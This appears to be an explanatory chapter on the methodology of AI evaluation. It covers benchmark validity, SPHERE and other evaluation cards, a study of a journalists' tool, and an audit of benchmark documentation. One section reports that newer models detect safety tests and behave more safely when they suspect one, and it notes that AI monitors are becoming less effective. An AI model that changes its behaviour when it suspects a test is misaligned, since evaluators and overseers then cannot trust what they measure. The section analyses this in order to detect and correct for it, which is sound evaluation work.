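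Comparing how different benchmarks rank models can also confirm a benchmark's label. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and its rankings matched those of other tests of excessive refusal far more closely than those of any capability benchmark.

Benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they measure different things. Among children aged five to twelve, for example, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but a tape measure still measures only height. Larger and better-trained models may similarly improve at both reasoning and knowledge, even if the two abilities are distinct. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a general factor. Weak correlations are also ambiguous, because a concept may combine several separate things. Their example is the Apgar score, a medical score that adds up five signs which need not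 occur together. "Safety" may well be similar, in which case each benchmark could be sound, but it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of safety as a whole.

### Which claims a trial can support

The trial guidelines set out what each kind of validity allows researchers to conclude. They cover construct, internal and external validity, and add two more principles. Statistical conclusion validity is whether the numbers support the claimed size and certainty of an effect. The other principle is whether outsiders can see, check and repeat the work. Applied to evaluation D, they lead to these limits:

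| If the study is strong on | The researchers can claim that | They still cannot claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The decisions they marked reflect how well people choose when to seek care | The chatbot caused any difference |
| Internal validity | Access to this version of the chatbot caused the difference between the groups | Other people or later versions would show the same effect |
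| External validity | The effect should also occur in a named wider group, such as UK adults with common illnesses | It would occur for everyone |
| Statistical conclusion validity | The effect has a particular size, within a stated margin | The effect is large enough to matter to patients |
| Openness to checking | Others can inspect the work and try to repeat it | The finding is correct |

Suppose the control group in D also had 200 people. If 60% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 90% of the chatbot's users, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 to 38. If 88% of the control group chose correctly, the difference is two points, with an interval from about −4 to 8. In that case, random assignment would still protect the comparison from bias, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot helped.

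The guidelines also warn that strength in one row cannot make up for weakness in another. A trial that proves a causal effect on a badly chosen outcome provides "a credible answer to the wrong question". They recommend writing each result as a single sentence that names the people and task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For evaluation D, that might be:

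Among UK adults who judged descriptions of illnesses, an hour's access to version 3 of the chatbot raised the share of correct decisions by an estimated 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 38) compared with their usual sources of information. It would take more evidence to know whether the effect extends to real illnesses.

The developer might prefer to write that "the chatbot improves people's medical judgment", but this doesn't fit the form because it omits the comparison and the version and changes the construct. A correct decision depends on what people know and can find out in the control group, but may depend mostly on describing symptoms clearly and following advice in the chatbot group. According to the guidelines, AI can change what an outcome measures in this way. In programming, for example, syntax, logic and debugging may be separate skills without AI but merge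 into finishing the task with it. Evaluation D can therefore show that people decide better with the chatbot, but not that they have become better judges of illness.

Random assignment also measures the effect of offering the chatbot, which may differ from the effect of using it. If 40 of the 200 people never open it, the result for the whole group understates any benefit to the other 160. Leaving out the 40 would make the comparison unfair, since people who ignore a chatbot may differ from those who use it. The guidelines recommend reporting the two effects separately. Their authors admit that the guidelines' own validity is unproven, since nobody has yet tested whether following them makes research better.

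### Does validity belong in the classification?

Readers can answer four of the five questions in this classification from a description of the study. For example, Evaluation D examined people using a system, compared their decisions with correct ones, involved 200 users and a control group, and lasted an hour for each user. Unlike those facts, the evaluation's validity depends on what is claimed about the result.

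Evaluation A's score is good evidence that the chatbot can answer questions from one medical exam, weak evidence that it can advise patients, and no evidence that patients will follow the advice. Whether evaluation A is valid therefore depends on which claim its score is used to support. The notation E: X → Y covers the evidence X, the procedure E and the verdict Y, but not the claim, which a person adds afterwards. Wallach and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

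Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores had become hard to tell apart. They point out that saturation weakens conclusions drawn from small differences in score but does not make a benchmark invalid. If ten models all score about 97% on grade-school mathematics, the benchmark still supports the claim that they can do grade-school mathematics, but not a claim about which is best.

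Attempts to give an evaluation a single validity score run into the same difficulty. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of three stages: the tasks, the simulated users and the judging. If these keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation keeps at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

or 42%. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and it is a useful reminder that several modest flaws can add up to a serious one. But each percentage depends on what the evaluation is for. Simulated patients who never lie might be adequate for testing whether the chatbot remembers a conversation and useless for testing whether it notices that someone is hiding a symptom.

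In SPHERE, the form these five questions come from, the question is how researchers validated an evaluation, which avoids some of this difficulty. Ma and colleagues recognise that this differs from the other four questions and call it "meta-evaluation". However, when they applied the form to 39 papers, their instructions were to mark reliability or validity only if the paper explicitly mentioned a technique for it. The marks therefore record what papers reported. A careful study that omitted the details would get no mark, and a poor study could get one for naming a technique that did not address its main weakness.

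A study can be marked for validity even if it addresses only one kind. The entry under validation for the study of AngleKindling, the journalists' tool, is counterbalancing, which means varying the order in which participants use two tools. This supports internal validity by preventing practice with one tool from giving the other an unfair advantage. It does not show that the journalists' ratings of helpfulness measure real help with their work, or that 12 US journalists represent the profession.

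There is still a good case for keeping the question. What researchers did to check their evaluation is a fact about the study, like the number of participants, and readers need it to decide how far to trust the result. The question may also remind researchers to do a check they would otherwise forget. Ma and colleagues asked two researchers whose papers were in the review how they would improve their evaluations, before and after they filled in the form. Afterwards both wanted to add a long-term study of real use, one of them "to increase ecological validity". This is very little evidence, since it comes from two people who only said what they wanted to do, but it is consistent with the purpose of the form.

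The other four questions also depend partly on purpose. For instance, whether a participant counts as an intended user depends on whom the developer built the system for. But once the developer has specified the users, that answer stays the same for every later reader, whereas validity has to be judged again for each new claim.

It is probably best to keep validation in the classification but tie each entry to a claim. For evaluation D, the developer could write: "Claim: access to the chatbot improves decisions about described illnesses. Evidence: random assignment, and correct decisions set by doctors in advance. Not tested: real illness, people over 80, later versions." A single mark for "validity" would leave out these details. Reliability is easier to include because researchers can report that repeated scores correlated at 0.9 without naming a use for the scores, but that figure applies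 only to the kind of people and items they tested.

### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation can lose validity when the model behaves differently during it than in everyday use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect, which threatens ecological validity. An unrealistic scenario, such as asking people to imagine an illness, also threatens ecological validity, but it may change their behavior in either direction, whereas a model that adjusts to a safety test is likely to look safer than it is.

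The effect on a result depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour then changes. If *s* is the share of conversations in which it suspects one,

failure rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of the conversations it treats as tests and in 5% of all others. If it treats 80% of the evaluation's conversations as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. If it treats only 10% of its conversations with the public as tests, the real failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.55%, more than three times as high. Running a million test conversations would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not close this gap.

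Test recognition can also distort comparisons between versions. If a new version has the same two failure rates but identifies 95% of the evaluation's conversations as likely tests, its measured failure rate falls to about 0.7%. The developer would see the measured rate halve even though the chatbot had improved only at recognising tests.

If the two failure rates are equal, *s* has no effect, so suspicion by itself does not invalidate a result. Researchers can check whether the rates are equal by comparing conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the conversations that prompt such remarks may be more contrived or differ in other ways. A stronger experiment would randomly add or remove the clues that reveal a test while leaving the patient's problem unchanged.

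A fault that appears during a test is evidence of a real problem. The absence of failures is much weaker evidence that the model is free of faults, because it may show only how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

Testers can make a test harder for a system to detect by using realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal it. They can also monitor systems in use. AIAIAI.FYI lists monitoring during training and internal use among OpenAI's methods, along with AI agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitors are often other AI models that read a system's actions and written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

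The most direct way to check whether a health chatbot's test reflects real use is to have the same doctors grade a random sample of real conversations alongside the test conversations, without knowing which are which. If they find dangerous advice in 1% of the test conversations and 4% of the real ones, the test has understated the danger. The developer would then have to find out why. One possible reason is that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the patients in the test conversations.

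## Evaluation cards and rival schemes, applied to one study

An evaluation card, such as SPHERE, is a short standard form on which researchers record how they carried out an evaluation. Other schemes divide evaluations differently. The easiest way to compare the strengths and gaps of all these schemes is to apply them to the same study.

### The making of SPHERE

Ma and colleagues made the card by affinity diagramming, a way of sorting ideas into groups. Nine researchers from fields such as NLP and human-computer interaction each listed what they considered important when evaluating systems in their own area. They discussed the lists, grouped related ideas, kept the groups that seemed most important, and arranged them under "what", "how", "who" and "when". Finally, they tried the card on two systems and revised it.

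The finished card has five dimensions, divided into eight categories with 18 possible marks, or "aspects":

| Dimension | Category | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| What | Component | Model, system |
| | Design goal | Effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction |
| How | Scope | Intrinsic, extrinsic |
| | Method | Quantitative, qualitative |
| Who | Human | Expert, user |
| | Automated | Static, generative |
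| When | Time scale | Immediate, short-term, long-term |
| Validation | Validation | Reliability, validity |

Belz and colleagues built QCET from criteria in published papers, whereas Ma and colleagues began SPHERE with what they knew from their own work. A list based on experience can include things that papers neglect, such as long-term studies, but it also depends on who took part in the discussion. Ma and colleagues do not consider the SPHERE card exhaustive. For example, it has no field for who ran or paid for an evaluation.

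### What the survey found

Ma and colleagues used the card to describe 39 systems from papers published between January 2022 and September 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "user", "system" and "LLM", had a language model screen the results, and checked the remaining papers by hand. Twenty-one of the systems came from HCI and 18 from NLP.

| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| HCI papers with an extrinsic evaluation | 20 of 21 |
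| NLP papers with an extrinsic evaluation | 10 of 18 |
| Papers with quantitative extrinsic results that reported only users' ratings | 8 of 25 |
| NLP papers with user evaluations that recruited experts in the subject | 3 of 13 |
| Papers with more than 30 participants | 5 of 39 |
| Papers that studied a system in everyday use | 2 of 39 |

"Extrinsic" here follows Ma and colleagues' definition, which includes users' opinions of a system. Thirty papers had an extrinsic evaluation, but only 17 of them (25 − 8) supported it with numbers other than ratings. Fewer may have measured an effect on people's work, since some of those 17 could have counted clicks or messages.

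The gap between the two fields is large, but the sample is small and covers only systems with an explicit interface. It also includes only research papers, so it doesn't show how companies evaluate their products. Ma and colleagues worry that small studies may not generalise and may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. The importance of these limits depends on a study's design, as one small study illustrates.

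### Twelve journalists and two tools

AngleKindling, which Petridis and colleagues presented in 2023, helps journalists find story angles in press releases. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 picked out the main points of a press release and proposed angles. The interface linked the angles to historical background and earlier New York Times articles.

The study compared AngleKindling with INJECT, an existing tool for journalists. According to Ma and colleagues' card, the 12 journalists were each paid $30 for a session of up to an hour. Each journalist described their background, watched a demonstration of each tool, and had 15 minutes with each to look for a story idea. After using a tool, they rated its helpfulness, the pursuable angles it offered, and its mental demand on seven-point scales. They also rated individual features and were interviewed. The researchers varied the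 order of the tools and the press releases.

Every journalist used both tools, so each person's results with one could be compared with their results with the other. Petridis and colleagues tested the differences in the three ratings with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to account for running several tests. For three tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

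A simple calculation shows what 12 people can establish. If the tools were equally good and nobody gave a tied rating, each journalist would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a lopsided result would then be:

at least 10 of 12 favour the same tool: 2 × (66 + 12 + 1)/4096 ≈ 0.039

at least 11 of 12 favour the same tool: 2 × (12 + 1)/4096 ≈ 0.006

By this test, 11 of the 12 would have to agree. The Wilcoxon test that Petridis and colleagues used also uses the size of each difference, so it can detect a somewhat less uniform preference. A study of this size can therefore establish a strong preference shared by nearly everyone but would probably miss a modest one.

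### The same study under five schemes

Three of the other schemes are familiar: HALIE's distinctions between target, perspective and criterion; Belz and colleagues' division into criterion, mode and design; and Weidinger and colleagues' layers. The fifth is Eval Factsheets, a form with 27 questions, some of them mandatory. Bordes and colleagues developed it after analysing hundreds of evaluations of language, vision, speech and other systems. Its sections cover context (who made the evaluation, when and why), scope (what it measures), structure (what data it uses), method (how it works and who judges) and alignment (why people should trust it).

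The SPHERE row below follows the published card. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the same description of the study.

| Scheme | Classification of the AngleKindling study |
|---|---|
| SPHERE | The system; effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction; extrinsic; quantitative and qualitative; judged by experts who are also intended users; short-term; one check for validity, none for reliability |
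| HALIE | Target: output (pursuable angles) and process (helpfulness, mental demand). Perspective: first-person only. Criterion: mostly quality |
| Belz and colleagues | Criteria: pursuable angles, helpfulness, mental demand. Mode: subjective, absolute, intrinsic. Design: 12 journalists who each use two tools in varied order |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human interaction layer |
| Eval Factsheets | Context: research, 2023. Scope: quality of story ideas, with text as input and output. Structure: press releases, no reference answers, small. Method: human experts, access to outputs only. Alignment: comparison with INJECT, varied order |

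SPHERE gives the best quick picture of the study. It is the only one of the five with separate places for the participants' expertise, their role as intended users and the time scale. Its main gap is that it doesn't separate measurements from opinions. The short version of the card describes effectiveness as "how many pursuable angles were generated", which sounds like a count, but the longer version shows that it was a seven-point rating. Efficiency was also a rating, based on mental effort, rather than a measurement of time. The numerical evidence for all three design goals on the card consists of the same 12 people's opinions.

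This is easier to see with HALIE, because all four of its third-party combinations are empty. Petridis and colleagues could have filled two of these by asking editors to judge the angles without knowing which tool produced them, and by logging how long each journalist took to find a usable angle. But mental demand doesn't fit naturally into HALIE, because it is neither process quality nor quite a preference. HALIE also classifies helpfulness as quality, while the SPHERE card puts it under satisfaction.

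Belz and colleagues' scheme draws attention to what each rating means. A journalist might call an angle pursuable because it is original, because the sources are easy to reach or because an editor would accept it, and these are different criteria. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a longer form by Shimorina and Belz, would help here because it has fields for the exact question judges answered and for how researchers recruited them. The ratings are intrinsic in Belz and colleagues' scheme but extrinsic in SPHERE, because the two schemes define those words differently.

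The comparison also fails QCET's condition for measuring user satisfaction, because AngleKindling and INJECT differ in more than their outputs. The journalists may have liked the links to old articles more than the angles themselves. The ratings of individual features and the interviews help show whether they did, but the decomposition into criterion and mode has no obvious place for an interview meant to find out why a tool failed.

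Weidinger and colleagues' layers describe the study in the least detail but are the most useful for identifying what it left out. Nobody tested whether GPT-3's angles misrepresented the press releases, which is a capability question. The study also could not show how journalism would change if many newsrooms used the tool. They might all find the same few angles in the same press release, even if every journalist was pleased with the results. The layers do not help readers decide how far to trust the ratings.

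Eval Factsheets would prompt Petridis and colleagues to record where the press releases came from. SPHERE has no field for this, but it could matter a great deal, because a tool might do well on a technical announcement and badly on a local council's budget. The form describes the people in the study less well. "Expert judges" is the closest option, but these experts used the tool and did not just mark its output. Any evaluation with fewer than 1,000 samples counts as "small", so studies of 12 and 900 people would get the same label. It is also unclear whether the samples here are journalists, sessions or press releases. Bordes and colleagues' three worked examples are all benchmarks, which may explain the poor fit.

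SPHERE had an advantage in this comparison because Ma and colleagues tried out and revised the card on two systems, one of which was AngleKindling. The test would be fairer with a study that was not used to develop any of the schemes.

### Sorting by research tradition

Burden and colleagues instead sort evaluations by research tradition. Their six traditions include benchmarking, safety "evals", studies of real-world impact, and the formal testing and verification common in engineering. Researchers in each tradition have different goals, methods and reporting habits.

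A reader who learns that a paper belongs to the benchmarking tradition can guess that it examines a model, involves no users, compares answers with a key and reports an average. The tradition also helps explain these choices, since researchers tend to use the methods their colleagues and reviewers expect. The difference between HCI and NLP papers in Ma and colleagues' survey is one of tradition in this sense.

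Such labels work poorly for studies that borrow from two traditions. *ChatBench* took its questions from a benchmark but gave them to people who could talk to a chatbot. AngleKindling probably belongs with studies of real-world impact because it involves professionals and a realistic task, but the journalists had 15 minutes with each tool and didn't have to publish anything. A scheme with separate questions can describe these mixtures. It can also describe combinations no tradition has tried, so it is more useful for designing a study.

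### Do different people fill in the card the same way?

A classification is of little use if two careful readers put the same study in different places. Six of SPHERE's makers independently coded two of the 39 papers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works with any number of coders:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

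Their alpha was 0.69, so they disagreed 31% as often as chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and accepted values down to about 0.67 only for tentative ones.

By that standard the result is just acceptable. It is based on only two papers, so an unusually clear or confusing one could change the figure a lot. Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary use, because these coders had helped design the card and knew what each mark was supposed to mean. After discussing their disagreements, they divided the other 37 papers among themselves. The discussion may well have improved their consistency, but they did not report a second measurement.

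Ma and colleagues' examples show where coders might differ. Their card for AngleKindling marks the study as extrinsic only, but they write that both of their example studies include intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations. The definitions of "extrinsic" are hard to apply to users' ratings, so even Ma and colleagues can classify the same study in two ways.

A classification can also hide missing information, as it does in the other example, LearnLM-Tutor, an AI tutor based on Google's Gemini 1.0. In one of its evaluations, about 60 experts in teaching rated around 1,500 of each model's turns in tutoring sessions. The original paper did not report how long this took, so Ma and colleagues marked the evaluation as immediate, the same mark they would give to a script that runs in a second. "Not reported" would have been more accurate and would have let readers distinguish a missing fact from a short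 evaluation.

### Are the dimensions independent?

Bordes and colleagues call their five dimensions "orthogonal", meaning that each describes something separate. Ma and colleagues don't make this claim for SPHERE, but the card's layout suggests it. If the dimensions were independent, knowing who or what judged an evaluation wouldn't help a reader predict how long it lasted.

The published annotations suggest otherwise. The first ten entries on the website for SPHERE divide as follows:

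| | Marked immediate | Not marked immediate |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated evaluator | 5 | 0 |
| Without an automated evaluator | 2 | 3 |

All five papers with an automated evaluator have the "immediate" mark, compared with two of the other five. Ten papers can't establish a pattern by themselves. If the two marks were unrelated, the chance that all five papers with an automated evaluator would be among the seven marked immediate is

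7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12

or about 8%. But Ma and colleagues' definitions leave little doubt, because they count automated benchmarks as immediate. In the LearnLM-Tutor card, they marked another evaluation as immediate "since it uses a generative evaluator". The duration follows from the choice of judge, and nobody had to look it up.

An "automated" study is nearly always "immediate" too, but a study can be immediate without any automated evaluator, for instance if researchers analyse how quickly people click.

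The same ten entries show a similar pattern for scope. All five papers with an automated evaluator are marked intrinsic, as are two of the other five. These marks tend to appear together because they describe how benchmarking is usually done. A developer who adds one benchmark to a user study can gain "static", "immediate" and "intrinsic" at once, which will make the card look much more varied even though the study has only one new source of evidence.

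Eval Factsheets also has overlaps. If a benchmark runs a model's code to see whether it works, the form records this twice, under structure as the source of the correct answer and under method as the type of judge. "Reference-free" appears in both sections too.

Some overlap is harmless on a form that describes one evaluation. It can also help reveal mistakes, since a card that lists a static evaluator and a duration of three months would be worth checking. Overlap is a bigger problem when researchers count marks across many papers, because a rise in "immediate" evaluations might mean only that more papers had added a benchmark.

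SPHERE's survey makes the overlap harder to study because it has one set of marks for each paper. If a paper tested a model with a script and then watched journalists use the product for an hour, its entry would include "static", "user", "immediate" and "short-term", but it wouldn't show that the script took seconds and the journalists' session took an hour. One of the ten entries has too few marks instead. It records an extrinsic, qualitative evaluation but no evaluator, human or automated, and no duration.

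A separate card for each evaluation, an option Ma and colleagues suggest, would solve the first problem. LearnLM-Tutor's makers evaluated it in seven ways, two of which Ma and colleagues describe on separate cards. In one, experts rated the tutor's turns. In the other, a language model, PaLM 2, judged the tutor's replies on a set of teaching tasks. The experts agreed poorly with one another, with an alpha of 0.3, while the language model's scores reportedly correlated well with human judgments. If both evaluations were on a single card, a reader could easily attach one of these results to the wrong one.

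### Do cards help the people who use them?

Ma and colleagues tested SPHERE in two ways. In one, two researchers reconsidered their own evaluations, and one of them wanted to add a long-term study and statistical tests for repeated runs of the model.

For the other test, they recruited two PhD students, one in NLP and one in HCI. Each read a paper from the other's field and wrote a plan for repeating its evaluation. Each then received the paper's SPHERE card and revised the plan, and the paper's authors reviewed both versions. The revised plans were more detailed and more accurate. The HCI student, whose first plan included only the user study, added an automated evaluation and a case study.

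That omission is a believable example of how a card can help, because people tend to notice the methods they already know. But the test is weak evidence that the card caused the improvement. Both students saw the card second, so they also had more time and a second chance to correct their plans. Petridis and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of their two tools. A better test of SPHERE would give some students the card and others the same extra time with the paper, then count how many details each plan got right. An even better test would have other researchers try to repeat the evaluation from the plans.

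Ma and colleagues accept that their test was limited and call for quantitative studies of the card's effectiveness. There is some reason to think a card can remind researchers of a method or a missing check, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better evaluations.

### When nobody fills in the form

A card can help only if somebody fills it in properly. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which Heger and colleagues interviewed people who build machine-learning systems about a similar form for describing datasets. Many of them thought documentation took time away from more important work, and some entered as little as possible. Researchers could also fill in SPHERE minimally if a journal or an employer made it compulsory.

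Even Bordes and colleagues make mistakes when filling in their own form. Their example for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, gives its size as "large" with 14 million images, but their definitions put anything above a million in the "very large" category. They describe MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which fits the voting site Chatbot Arena better.

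Bordes and colleagues point out that one factsheet for a benchmark can serve every report that includes a result from it. This is a good reason to document a popular benchmark, but it applies much less to a study like AngleKindling's, which took place once and has one main report.

The best reply to the objection is that software can fill in many of the fields. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform that does this for AI benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. To decide what it should record, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run or rely on evaluations. Two reviewers coded 730 recommendations from the papers, with kappas between 0.87 and 0.90 where each recommendation could have only one label. They agreed much more than SPHERE's coders did, although sorting a written recommendation is probably easier than working out what a study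 did.

The platform combines descriptions of benchmarks, evaluation results and facts about models. Existing software uses a language model to describe each benchmark from its paper and public files, then checks the description for factual consistency. Scores and the settings used to produce them come from a shared database, and facts about the models come from public catalogues. The platform also matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that results from different sources go into one record.

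Each record has four signals, which indicate whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The platform shows what is missing but does not grade anyone. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary for people such as regulators.

### An audit of about 102,000 results

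By June 2026, the platform held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic field for repeating the test. The temperature setting was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%. Both the model's developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside groups' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' contained none.

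Missing settings make it hard to explain why scores differ. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Of the 181 measurements reported by at least two organisations, 94 had scores that differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for short and long benchmarks.

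Documentation of the benchmarks was also thin, with a median completeness of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the platform's 28 fields. This figure doesn't measure how much necessary information benchmark makers leave out, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated description. Among the 118 benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the documentation was 93% complete for the 64 with such a description and 11% complete for the other 54.

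If that split is typical, the overall median is low because most benchmarks had no generated description. Processing another 107 would mean that more than half of all the benchmarks had one, and the median could jump to around 90% even if benchmark makers wrote nothing new. The 10.7% therefore reflects how much documentation had reached the platform in usable form, rather than how much existed. The figure for missing settings may be weak in the same way, because a developer might give the temperature in an appendix that the software never linked to the score. In either case, readers who rely on the shared record still lack the information.

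The audit also supports the objection about voluntary forms. One field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, relies on developers to fill it in, and it was empty throughout the collection. The platform was new, so developers had had little time to respond, but the field still contrasts sharply with those filled automatically.

### What extraction cannot recover

Reuel and colleagues left out fields for decisions that are rarely published, because software can extract only what somebody has written down. These decisions include what researchers committed to before a test, what they learned from trial runs, and what they changed halfway through. Reuel and colleagues suggest recording them through preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect any data. The platform has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark.

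User studies depend heavily on decisions of this kind, so they most need a record of what happened, but they are also the hardest to document automatically. If Petridis and colleagues had rewritten a question after the first two journalists misunderstood it, or if several journalists had declined to take part because they disliked AI, a language model could not record this unless the paper mentioned it. The platform is also designed for benchmark scores, so it has no obvious place for a comparison of two tools by 12 people.

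Extraction can also repeat a misleading description. Software that read only the short SPHERE card for AngleKindling could record effectiveness as a count of angles and mark the field complete. A person would have to compare the entry with the questionnaire to discover that effectiveness was actually measured by a rating. Reuel and colleagues warn that their completeness score doesn't measure rigour.

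Software can collect settings, versions, dates and scores, which are tedious to copy and easy to check. Researchers can then concentrate, preferably while the study is under way, on a few questions that only they can answer: what result they expected, what they changed, whom they failed to recruit, and what they meant by a word such as "pursuable".
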